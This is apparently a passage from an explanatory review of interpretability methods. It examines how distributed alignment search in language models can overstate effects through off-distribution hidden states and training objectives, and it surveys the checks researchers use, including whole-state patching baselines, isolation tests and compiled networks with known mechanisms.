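Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being made. The diagonal swap in the copying network gives (3, 2, 1), which differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this difference does not change the output. The divergence is harmless to the claim that the hidden state as a whole determines the answer 5, but it could badly mislead someone who wanted to know which of the three numbers carries the input.

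### Keeping the search close to natural states

The researchers' remedy is to train the map to avoid divergence. For each swap, they collect natural hidden states from inputs that have the variable values the swap is supposed to produce, and average them to get a target *t*. If *h*′ is the hidden state after the swap, the extra loss is

½ |*h*′ − *t*|² − ½ cos(*h*′, *t*)

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. They add this to the usual DAS loss, multiplied by a weight that controls how strongly the search should avoid unnatural states.

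They tried this on the Alpaca price task with Boundless DAS. With a small weight on the extra loss, the altered states moved closer to natural ones, while the IIA stayed about the same and may have improved slightly. So at least some of the divergence in that experiment wasn't necessary for its high score. The method needs suitable natural states, and the original data had so few that the researchers had to generate new inputs.

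They also tested a modified version that compares the swapped and natural states only within the subspaces assigned to the variables. They used it in place of the usual DAS loss, on artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. It reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA on the original task had little room to improve, and rose from 0.997 to 0.9988. The benefit was clearer when they trained the map on closely spaced classes and tested it on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Maps that caused less divergence in training did better on the other set, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in those scores.

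This is encouraging, but the modified version has only worked in simple artificial settings. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot reliably distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and their loss penalises both.

The extra loss should at least discourage the dormant route. In the MLP version of the copying network, the natural target for the first two numbers is (5, 0), while the diagonal swap gives (3, 2). A strong penalty would turn the learned direction towards the first number alone, where the swap reaches the target exactly but no longer changes the output. The search could then satisfy the extra loss or the DAS loss, but not both, and the researcher could tell from this conflict that the layer doesn't normally carry the signal. With a weak penalty, the search could keep most of the diagonal and still achieve a high IIA.

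## How much of a learned effect does the network itself produce?

In GPT-2 Small, the direction that DAS learned inside an idle MLP had a much larger effect than the whole MLP. A learned direction can also have a larger effect than the whole component when that component does contribute to the task. *Whose Effect Is It?*, the 2026 preprint by Tanyel and Ayvaz, points this out for the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine. Swapping along that direction reduced the gap between the two names by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference, while swapping the entire hidden state reduced it by 123.6%.

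Other published work has also found larger effects from patching a subspace than from patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a grammar benchmark by Arora and colleagues, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tigges and colleagues reported 109.8% for a sentiment direction at a site where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%.

Replacing only the part of the hidden state along the learned direction changes the output more than replacing the whole state, which is odd because the whole state includes that part. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that most of the extra effect comes from the training objective rather than the network, so the larger effect may not mean that the learned direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

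### An untrained reference

Each learned effect is compared with the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there on the source input.

They measure effects in log odds, as CausalGym does. One of their examples is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a model should complete with "great". The source input has unfavourable words in place of "sweet" and "cherished", so the model should complete it with "terrible". The total effect, *T*, is the change in the log odds of "terrible" over "great" when the researcher replaces the whole review with the source input. *G* is the effect of whole-state patching at a site, and *e* is the effect of a learned direction there. The excess is *e* − *G*.

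At the readout, the last hidden state before the output, *G* equals *T* exactly. Only a normalisation step and a final matrix come after it, and they have no other input that depends on the review, so replacing the readout with the source's gives the same output as the source run. The same is true of replacing the hidden states at every position of one layer, as long as the two inputs have the same length. Any effect above *T* at such a site is therefore more than the network produces when it reads the source input.

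At a single word in a middle layer, *G* can be smaller than *T* because later layers still use the other words' activations from the base run. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching either of the two changed words at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. *G* can also be larger than *T*. In Pythia-410m, patching both words at one of two middle layers moved the output by 120% to 122% of *T*, so a mixture of the two reviews had more effect than the unfavourable review itself. The reference inside the network therefore has to be *G* at the same site.

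### The effects of the parts add up

A first-order approximation explains the excess. Let Δ be the source hidden state minus the base one, and let *w* be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the hidden state. If we treat the later layers as linear, a change *v* to the hidden state changes the log odds by *w*·*v*.

Whole-state patching adds Δ to the base state, so

*G* ≈ *w*·Δ

A swap along a direction *u* adds only (*u*·Δ) *u*, so

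*e*(*u*) ≈ (*w*·*u*)(*u*·Δ)

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions, *u*₁ to *u*_d, one for each dimension of the hidden state. The changes along them add up to Δ, so their effects add up to *G*:

*e*(*u*₁) + *e*(*u*₂) + … + *e*(*u*_d) ≈ *G*

One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the others, taken together, move the output back.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The input changes the state by Δ = (1, 0), so the variable lies along the first axis. The gradient is *w* = (1, 1), so the output responds equally to both axes.

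| What the researcher swaps | Change to the hidden state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First axis, where the variable lies | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction 22.5° from the first axis | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction at right angles to that one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and the gradient, and is not the direction that carries the variable. A swap along it moves the state by 0.354 along the second axis, although changing the input doesn't move the state along that axis. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect because it undoes this movement. It isn't a second mechanism that opposes the first, since neither the movement nor its reversal occurs when the network runs normally.

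If the gradient were (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching would have no effect, but a swap along the diagonal would still have an effect of 0.5. This is another case of the dormant route, and the excess comes from a milder version of the same geometry.

For a single pair of inputs with an angle θ between Δ and the gradient, the largest possible effect is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ) × *G*

when θ is less than 90 degrees. At 45 degrees this is 1.21 times *G*, at 60 degrees 1.5 times, and at 80 degrees 3.4 times. The factor is 1 only when the input moves the state exactly along the gradient, which there is little reason to expect in a space with thousands of dimensions.

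### Beating a random direction is easy

Researchers often compare a learned subspace with random ones of the same size. The same algebra shows why this is an easy test to pass. In a random set of *d* perpendicular directions, each has the same expected effect, and together they have the effect *G*. The expected effect is therefore *G*/*d* for a single random direction and *kG*/*d* for a random subspace of *k* dimensions.

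Each hidden state in Pythia-1b has 2,048 numbers, so a random direction should have about 0.05% of the effect of patching the whole state. A learned direction with 5% of the whole-state effect would have about 100 times the effect of a random one. This estimate is consistent with the published CausalGym scores, where random directions score between 0.00 and 0.02 times as much as whole-state patching.

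Comparing the learned subspace with a random one shows that the direction matters. The comparison is more demanding for large subspaces, because a random quarter of the hidden state should have about a quarter of the whole effect. But only the learned subspace was found by a search, so the comparison can't show whether the search found what the network uses or a direction that exaggerates it.

### Losses that favour overshooting

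The network and the inputs determine how large an effect each direction would have. The training loss determines which direction the search selects.

DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy, as in CausalGym and *MIB*. Suppose the model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.80 when it reads the unfavourable review. Whole-state patching at the readout reproduces this probability exactly, for a loss of 0.22. A direction that raises the probability to 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01, so training favours it, even though the review itself produces only 0.80. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives effect-seeking, because a larger effect always scores better. Another common objective for DAS, the difference between the raw scores of the two answers, is also effect-seeking and has no upper limit.

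A target-aimed objective is lowest when the effect *e* equals a chosen target *T*. The main example is the squared error (*e* − *T*)², averaged over pairs. With this loss, an effect of 2*T* is as bad as no effect.

Differences of averages, linear probes and principal components don't use the effect of the swap. If the two states in every pair differ only along one line, a difference of averages recovers that line, and swapping along it has the same effect as patching the whole state.

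CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps the swap from DAS and changes the loss. They argued that maximising the probability of an answer makes interventions prone to overfitting. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the swap with those in the source run. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the film example, a swap that raised "terrible" to 0.99 would now count as an error, because the source run gives it 0.80. The loss also covers the probabilities of all the other tokens, so CDAS isn't aimed strictly at *T*.

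*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* also changes the objective, by penalizing unnatural hidden states, but this limits overshooting only indirectly. A swap along one direction never moves the state further than the full difference between base and source, but the two-dimensional example shows that a shorter move can have a larger effect.

Researchers' other choices can favour large effects in the same way. Arora and colleagues chose the learning rate for DAS by comparing average effects on a separate set of examples. In the smallest Pythia model, the average effect by the end of training was 1.63 with the rate used in earlier work and 3.91 with the rate they adopted. Choosing the rate this way was reasonable for getting the best out of each method, but the network was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the learning rate.

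### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on 90 tasks in 14 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks cover grammar, sentiment, name completion and facts about entities such as cities. For each task in each model, they trained single directions at the readout with several losses, starting from the same three random directions each time, and measured the effects on test pairs.

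The analysis covers the 1,168 cases that had enough test pairs and a total effect clearly above zero. In 1,124 of these, at least one direction could exceed *T* on the test pairs. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded *T* in 1,096 of those 1,124 cases, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times *T*, depending on the model. With the squared error, the median distance from *T* was 3%. CDAS also came close, with medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times *T*, though individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times *T*.

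This is strong evidence about what causes the excess at the readout, because the network, the data and the starting directions were the same throughout. The excess also persists on held-out examples, and training for ten passes through the data instead of one made little difference.

The exceptions fit the explanation as well. In 27 of the 28 cases where cross-entropy failed to exceed *T* although some direction could, the sentences tested words such as "ever", which need a negative word like "no" earlier on. The base answer in these cases was always "ever", and the models typically gave it a probability below 1%. Most of the largest possible effect came from making "ever" even less likely. That changes the log odds a great deal, but it hardly changes the probability of the source's answer, which is all that cross-entropy measures. (In the remaining case, one of the three training runs lagged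 behind the others.)

The angle formula was also accurate. With one model excluded, the angle alone was enough to predict the largest effect before any training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model. For tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the average change in the state and the gradient was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times *T*.

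A single direction can't always exceed *T*. In a version of name completion with twenty names, the output has to move in different ways for different pairs, and the best single direction fell short of *T* in every model. With 16 directions, DAS exceeded *T* again.

Scoring by accuracy hides some of this but doesn't remove it. At the readout, the IIA of whole-state patching is the network's own accuracy on the source inputs. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly higher IIA than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded *T*. Sutter and colleagues had already noticed this with rotations. In 317 other cases, both methods got every test pair right, so IIA couldn't show the difference in their effects.

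### The excess inside the network

Most claims about mechanisms concern earlier layers, where *T* is no longer the right reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured *G* throughout six small models of up to a billion parameters. They divided each sentence into regions, such as the subject or the verb, and patched the last token of each region at every second layer. This gave 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 (90%) of them. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 *T*.

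Patching a single site may understate its role. If the model checks whether two words agree, for example, changing one of them may do nothing, although both matter. A more generous reference, *G*\*, is therefore the effect of whole-state patching at the site alone or the amount the site adds when one other region in the same layer is also patched, whichever is larger on the training pairs. The DAS effect still exceeded *G*\* at 15,998 sites.

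At 4,300 sites, DAS had a positive effect although *G*\* showed no significant positive effect. The median of these DAS effects was only 0.04 *T*, but one in ten was larger than 0.43 *T*. On a map of DAS effects, such a site would appear to be a place where the model handles the variable, but whole-state patching gives no support for that.

Much of the excess came through attention. An attention head at the last word gives each earlier word a weight, which sets how much information the head takes from that word. A swap at an earlier word can change both the information there and the weight. To separate these two effects, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps with all later attention weights fixed at their values from the base run. Over all the sites together, this removed 58% of the excess of DAS but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

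In the film review, at the word "cherished" in layer 10, the learned direction moved the answer by 0.86 *T*, compared with 0.09 *T* for whole-state patching. With the attention weights fixed, the learned effect fell to 0.09 *T*.

The same algebra explains how a swap along one direction can raise attention to a word when patching the whole state doesn't. An attention head calculates a score for each word, then turns the scores into weights. Let *a* be the gradient of the score for the patched word. Whole-state patching changes the score by about *a*·Δ, which is zero if the score doesn't depend on the difference between the two inputs. But swapping along a direction halfway between *a* and Δ then changes the score by half the product of their lengths. If the word's weight was 1%, raising its score by 4.6 brings the weight to 50%, and the last word then takes in far more of the patched word's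 contents.

Most sites inside the network carry only part of the total effect, so a squared error aimed at *T* pushes the learned effect above what the site contributes. With this loss, the learned effect ended up a median of 0.09 *T* above *G*, nearly as much as the 0.11 *T* with cross-entropy. CDAS has the same weakness, since its target is also the output of the complete source run. Aiming the squared error at each site's *G* instead kept the learned effect close to *G*.

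An untrained direction can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching. Outside the name-completion tasks, summed over all sites, the difference of averages had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. Training with a loss that rewards the effect does reliably lead towards directions of this kind.

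### CausalGym's ranking by effect

Arora and colleagues rank methods by the average log odds ratio at the best region of each layer. They also report whole-state patching in an appendix, where they describe it as significantly more expressive than the methods they rank. Dividing each method's published score by that of whole-state patching gives these medians over the 29 tasks:

| Method | Pythia, 14 million | Pythia, 410 million | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
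|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.06 | 2.09 | 2.47 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Difference of averages | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| First principal component | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

DAS is the only method that regularly exceeds whole-state patching, and the only one trained on the effect of the swap. The other methods fall below 1 partly because of the code error that swapped the base and source positions. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected it in the five smallest models, the difference of averages rose to 0.96–0.98 on the affected tasks and the probes rose to 0.96–1.00, while DAS stayed at 1.9–3.7.

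Individual tasks can be more striking than the medians. In one task, a sentence beginning "No consultant" should continue with "ever", and one beginning "The consultant" with "never". The 14-million-parameter model gets this right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Whole-state patching has an effect of 0.10, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1, while DAS has an effect of 5.50, which multiplies them by about 245. The code error doesn't affect this task. It is hard to see how DAS could have found the model's mechanism for choosing between the two words when the model has so little ability to choose between them.

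The selectivity scores had already reduced DAS's lead. Judged against whole-state patching, its high ranking shows that it is best at finding directions with large effects, but not that it locates the variable better than a probe does.

CausalGym's conclusions about where information travels hold up better. In Pythia-1b, CausalGym traced the negation from "No" to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same path. But DAS also has a strong effect at "No" in layers 6 to 8, between 1.1 and 1.4 times *T*, where whole-state patching has at most 0.06. Fixing the attention weights removes at least 97% of the DAS effect there. The network has apparently already passed the negation on to later words by those layers.

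The 109.8% sentiment score is weaker evidence of an excess over 100% than it first appeared. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on the same model, they got 114.7%, but with only a few dozen test prompts, the uncertainty ranged from 85% to 137%. Across seven models, they found no score reliably above 100% after accounting for the choice of the best layer. The original researchers had also trained the direction at the adjective alone and then applied it at every position, so they had not trained it for the intervention whose score they reported.

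### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to the untrained reference:

1. Measure *G*\*, the effect of whole-state patching at the site in its best context, and its margin of error. At the readout this is simply *T*.
2. Report the ratio *e*/*G*\*. If it is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
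3. If *G*\* isn't clearly above zero but *e* is, don't take *e* as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend measuring *e* again with attention fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs of the model per test pair, not counting the runs used to choose the context, and it works for a direction found by any method. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of *T*. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor.

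| Site | Learned effect | *G*\* | Ratio | Learned effect with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | – | 0.43 |

Without the check, "cherished" would look like a more important site than "sweet" at either layer, but the check reverses that order. Holding attention fixed can't replace the comparison with *G*\*, because neither of the effects in the last two rows depends much on attention.

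A ratio below 1 isn't evidence against a direction, since the site may need another region to have its full effect. A direction can also be wrong even when the ratio is 1. In the two-dimensional example, swapping along the gradient, (0.71, 0.71), changes the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of exactly 1, the same as the variable's own direction. Half of that effect comes from the second axis, which the input never changes. A squared error aimed at 1 couldn't distinguish the two directions, so training toward a target can produce an effect of the right size that comes partly from the wrong axis.

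### Where the reference falls short

Whole-state patching copies everything at the site, so it is a fair reference only when the hypothesis predicts that the patched network will give the source's answer. This is true of the film reviews and of CausalGym, but not of hypotheses with several variables. In the addition example, copying only the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should give 32, whereas whole-state patching at the readout gives 77. A low whole-state patching score on such a task doesn't mean the site lacks the carry. Many of the tests in *MIB* have this form, and DAS should beat whole-state patching on them. Researchers could still use the check if they chose pairs for which swapping the variable should give the source's answer. For the base 17 + 25, the source could be 10 + 22, which needs no carry and equals 32.

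A related objection is that a site may hold two signals with opposite effects on the output. A direction that isolates one of them would then have a larger effect than the whole site without overshooting. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one version of this objection. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the base and source often differ in noun as well as number, for example "senators" and "minister". When they rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, DAS still exceeded *T* at the readout in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. For sites inside the network, they reply that the output receives only the net effect. This is a good answer to how much the network produces through the site, but a weaker one to whether something at the site belongs to the mechanism, because a part can lie on a causal path even if another part cancels its effect.

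The reference *G*\* also misses some joint effects, because it combines a site with at most one other region in its layer and patches only the last token of each. If a model changes its answer only when three regions change together, *G*\* could be zero at all three. This matters most for the 4,300 sites where DAS seemed to act alone, because some of them may belong to larger groups.

Inside the network, the theory is less secure than the measurements. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, and the predicted excess ranked sites only moderately well. One of the 14 models, Gemma-2-9B, limits its final scores with a curved function, and the prediction often failed even at the readout until that limit was removed. The decision to treat this model separately was made after its results were seen. None of this affects the comparison between *e* and *G*, which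 relies only on running the model. But it means nobody can yet reliably calculate, before training, where inside a network a search will overshoot.

The experiments also covered a limited range of models and tasks. All the models were base models, without the further training that turns them into assistants. Inside the network, the experiments used only single directions and tested larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on only three tasks. The results for these larger models looked similar, with an excess at 1,322 of 1,352 sites.

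### Error or latent structure?

DAS leaves the network's weights frozen, as Geiger and colleagues specified, so the excess is the later layers' actual response to the altered state, not a measurement error. Wu and colleagues could say, as they did about the dormant route, that the search found causal structure that was already there.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison separates the effect that the network produces on the given inputs from the additional effect that a swap can produce. They don't try to settle what to call the additional effect, but suggest investigating whether any real input, and not just an edit, can open the same routes.

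I think the answer depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer a model may find the latent structure useful even if the model never uses the route without intervention. A claim about the mechanism behind a behaviour concerns how the model processes ordinary text. If the last word normally doesn't attend to "cherished" at layer 10, then a swap that makes it do so is little evidence of how the model classifies film reviews. Even if the model used that route on some other text, the route would be part of the mechanism for that text, and we would still need separate evidence that it helps classify the reviews.

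## What independent evidence can confirm a learned subspace?

DAS trains a subspace using only the network's output after a swap, so other kinds of evidence are less likely to be a product of the search itself. Researchers can check which components write information to the subspace and which read it, and whether the swap leaves unrelated answers unchanged. They can also run DAS on a network whose mechanism they already know, to see whether it finds that mechanism.

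### A direction between known heads

Makelov and colleagues found their misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task, where they also found a direction that they think DAS got right. In this task, the model completes "Then, Mary and John were working at the office. John decided to give a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had mapped the circuit for this task by intervening on whole components. In that circuit, four heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position signal, and later heads, called name movers, read it. The signal should therefore be in the residual stream at the last token, just after layer 8, which is where Makelov and colleagues trained a single direction.

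The direction was tested on pairs of sentences that give the same names in opposite orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", and then repeat John. The right answer to both is "Mary". But if the model runs on one sentence and takes only the position signal from the other, it should choose the name in the wrong position and answer "John". Neither sentence normally produces this answer, so a direction that copied the other sentence's answer would give "Mary" and fail the test.

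| Swapped in the residual stream | Share of the gap closed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of the learned direction that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Rest of the learned direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Closing more than 100% of the gap between the two names' raw scores makes the wrong name the more likely one on average.

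Makelov and colleagues calculated the gradient direction without using the results of any swap. A name mover head gives each name an attention score and copies mostly from the name with the higher score. For three of these heads, they calculated which small change to the hidden state would most shift the difference between the two scores, then averaged the results over heads and examples. The scores depend almost linearly on the hidden state, so a direction calculated from small changes should also be meaningful for large ones.

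The learned direction and the gradient direction have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a search for large effects will move towards whatever the later heads read, even if the network never writes anything there. A direction halfway between a disconnected direction and a dormant one has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dormant one, so a spurious direction could have resembled the gradient almost as closely.

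The swap along the gradient direction is better evidence. It closed 111.5% of the gap, whereas a swap along a dormant direction would do almost nothing, so the order of the names changes what the name movers read.

Makelov and colleagues also measured how much each attention head and MLP adds along the learned direction at the last token. Only the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified added different amounts for the two name orders. The layer 8 MLP did not, although a swap along the misleading direction inside it changes its output in a direction close to the learned one. This check therefore distinguishes the learned direction from the misleading one, even though swaps along either affect the name movers in much the same way.

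To check whether the name movers read the learned direction, they removed the part that those heads do not read. This part is harder to define in the residual stream than in an MLP, because the later heads together read every direction. They therefore considered only three name movers, which read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The learned direction had 91% of its length in those dimensions, compared with about half for a random direction. Swapping along that part alone still closed 127.5% of the gap, whereas the MLP direction lost most of its effect in the corresponding test. The learned direction therefore passed. A failure would have been hard to interpret, because Wu and colleagues showed that tests of this sort can reject good explanations.

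The result also held for a 100-dimensional subspace, which flipped 89% of answers. It still flipped 86% after the splitting procedure that had removed most of the effect inside the MLP. The researchers also looked at ordinary web text with unusually high or low values along the direction, and at how the name movers' attention changed when they removed the direction. These checks go beyond the training sentences, but the researchers present representative examples rather than a systematic count.

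Together, these experiments trace a path from the order of the names, through the writing heads and the direction, to the reading heads and the answer. This is close to what Craver and colleagues mean by causal betweenness. But the evidence depends on Wang and colleagues' map of the circuit, which took a lot of work even for a small model, and researchers often use DAS because they have no such map.

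### The accepted direction also overshoots

Intervening on the learned direction closed more of the gap than intervening on the whole hidden state, and it flipped 20 percentage points more of the answers. A large excess like this was one reason to distrust other learned directions, so this one also needs an explanation.

The training objective is the most likely cause. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to maximize the difference between the raw scores, so the objective still favored a larger effect after the subspace had matched the effect of the whole state. The gradient direction was not trained this way, and its effect stayed below that of the whole state.

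This pattern roughly fits the two-dimensional example in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where swapping along the gradient has the same effect as patching the whole state, and only a mixture of the gradient and the change in the state has a larger effect. In the experiment, the gradient direction has a somewhat smaller effect than the whole state, perhaps because it accounts for only three heads. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the learned direction does better than the gradient because it can also influence other heads, including some backups for the name movers.

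Alternatively, the hidden state may also contain a weaker signal about name order that has the opposite effect and that the learned direction leaves out. The published figures can't rule this out.

I don't think the excess should make us reject the direction. The evidence for it is which heads write and read it, and that evidence would be just as strong if the swap had closed 110% of the gap. DAS seems to have found a real signal but tilted the direction enough to exaggerate its effect. From the 140.7% figure alone, though, we couldn't tell this direction from one that overshoots at a site the network doesn't use.

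### Does the swap leave other answers alone?

A subspace may carry much other information besides the variable a researcher is looking for. The loss in ordinary DAS doesn't penalise an intervention's side effects, so checking for them provides a further test. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, latitude, longitude and time zone.

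Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for a city's continent. The source input is "Tokyo is a large city". If the base input is "Paris is in the continent of", the swap should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". If it is "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". Two scores measure these requirements, and a third averages them:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the chosen attribute takes the source's value.
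- Isolate is the share of swaps that leave another attribute at the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolate)

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, making each swap at the last token of the entity's name. One set of tests used new entities in familiar sentence templates, and the other used familiar entities in new templates. These are the Disentangle scores, averaged over the five types of entity:

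| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A baseline intervention that never changed any answer would have a Cause score near zero and an Isolate score near 95%, since Llama2-7B gets about that share of the prompts right. Its Disentangle score would be about 48%, so ordinary DAS is less than ten points better than this baseline.

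The separate scores are more informative. On new cities, intervening on the DAS subspace for a city's country changed the country in 83.8% of cases, but left the city's other attributes unchanged in only 30.1%. The subspace would be a good candidate for the model's country variable if the interchange test were the only evidence, but the side effects suggest that it carries much of the city's identity, similar to how BERT's supposed implication subspace held the identities of words.

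A side effect doesn't always mean the subspace is wrong, though. If a model works out the continent from the country, then moving Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia. This would lower the subspace's Isolate score even if the subspace were exactly right. Huang and colleagues note that some attributes may not be fully separable in the model, and that learning this is useful in itself. All five methods they trained with labels had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude. The methods have different objectives, so the difficulty probably comes from Llama2-7B rather than from any one method.

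Multi-task DAS adds side effects to the loss, so training penalises a swap that changes the wrong attribute. For a city's country, this raised the Isolate score from 30.1% to 82.7% and lowered the Cause score from 83.8% to 65.6%. The intervention is more specific, but the Isolate score is no longer the independent evidence it was for ordinary DAS, because the search was trained to improve it. Testing on new cities still shows that the isolation generalises.

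The combined loss can also produce a subspace that has almost no effect. For the past tense of new verbs, ordinary DAS scored 92.0% on Cause and 11.9% on Isolate, while the multi-task version scored 1.2% on Cause and 88.4% on Isolate. Researchers should therefore report both scores, not just their average.

Isolation depends on the network as well as the loss. With the same multi-task training, the Isolate score for a city's country rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. This suggests Llama2-7B gradually separates the attributes as it processes the city's name. But a swap that changes only one attribute could still work through a route the model doesn't normally use. If a swap made a later head attend to the city's name and copy only its continent, it would pass the isolation test even if the head rarely or never did this on ordinary text.

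### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers don't know an ordinary language model's true mechanism in advance, so they can't check a learned subspace against it. One solution is to build a network from a known program. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that translates a short, readable program into transformer weights, so researchers know what each part of the network is for.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses this compiler to make two networks that mark where an "a" is followed by a "b". One network uses a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the results. They agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of up to four letters, so only an experiment on their internal states could tell them apart. The paper's interventions can do this, but according to the paper,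 allowing a broader family of explanations can remove the difference. This is similar to Sutter and colleagues' dilemma about flexible maps.

Another approach is to train a network to follow a known program, as interchange intervention training does, but such a network might still compute part of the answer outside the intended components. *InterpBench* (2024) therefore also requires that swapping a component outside the intended circuit should not change the answer. It provides 86 transformers trained this way, and reports that methods for finding circuits behave similarly on them and on naturally trained models.

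Swapping one unused component at a time may still not guarantee that the network follows the intended program. Evan, a researcher who describes later work on the method in a LessWrong post, suspects that two unused heads could both duplicate a step of the program, and a later layer could discard the output of whichever one differed from the rest. Evan's version swaps random groups of unused components together to make this harder.

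Few researchers seem to have tested DAS on networks like these. The most direct test is by Sutter and colleagues, who trained one of two equivalent logical formulas into each network. Rotations scored higher for the formula that had been trained in, so DAS could identify the mechanism when both candidates were available. A researcher who had thought only of the wrong formula might have taken its middling score as partial support.

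A more demanding test would run DAS inside the components that a trained-in circuit leaves unused. The training in *InterpBench* makes it harmless to swap these components whole, but one direction inside an MLP can change the answer even when swapping the whole MLP is harmless, as happened in GPT-2 Small. Any DAS success in an unused component would be a false pass, so researchers could count how often these occur.

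Good results on these networks may not carry over to ordinary models. *Tracr* lists limited realism among its drawbacks and says that researchers will likely never use it to compile a full language model. A compiled network contains little besides its program, while an ordinary one holds much information that it doesn't use for the task. DAS can exploit such information, as it apparently did in the partly randomised BERT, so small compiled networks would make false passes look rarer than they are in ordinary models. Trained-in circuits have a different problem. Unlike ordinary language models, they are trained to respond correctly to interchange interventions, so their variables are probably unusually easy to swap.

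### Each check and what it can miss

| Check | Failure it can detect | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | The subspace fits accidents of the training pairs | An artificial push, or a computation in the map, that works on every example |
| Arbitrary labels | The search can produce answers unrelated to the task | A spurious route that works only for the real answers |
| Untrained networks | The architecture and the inputs are enough for a high score | Misuse of information that only a trained network contains |
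| Rival high-level models | Another hypothesis fits as well or better | A better hypothesis that nobody tried |
| Rotations only | A flexible map does the computation itself | Dormant routes |
| Penalty for unnatural hidden states | The swap works only by producing states that real inputs don't | A wrong label for a subspace whose swaps look natural |
| Comparison with whole-state patching | The effect exceeds what the network produces at the site | A wrong direction whose effect has the right size |
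| Isolation | The subspace carries much more than the named variable | A dormant route that affects only one attribute |
| Components that write and read the subspace | The network doesn't use the subspace to pass on the information | Mistakes or gaps in the known circuit |
| Networks with known mechanisms | The method often selects the wrong part | Problems that arise only in large, naturally trained networks |

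An invented example shows how the checks work together. A model reads "The stew contains beef and rice" and then says whether the dish is vegetarian. A researcher trains one DAS direction at the word "rice" in layer 12, using pairs of descriptions in which the other ingredient is either meat or a vegetable, and gets an IIA of 98%.

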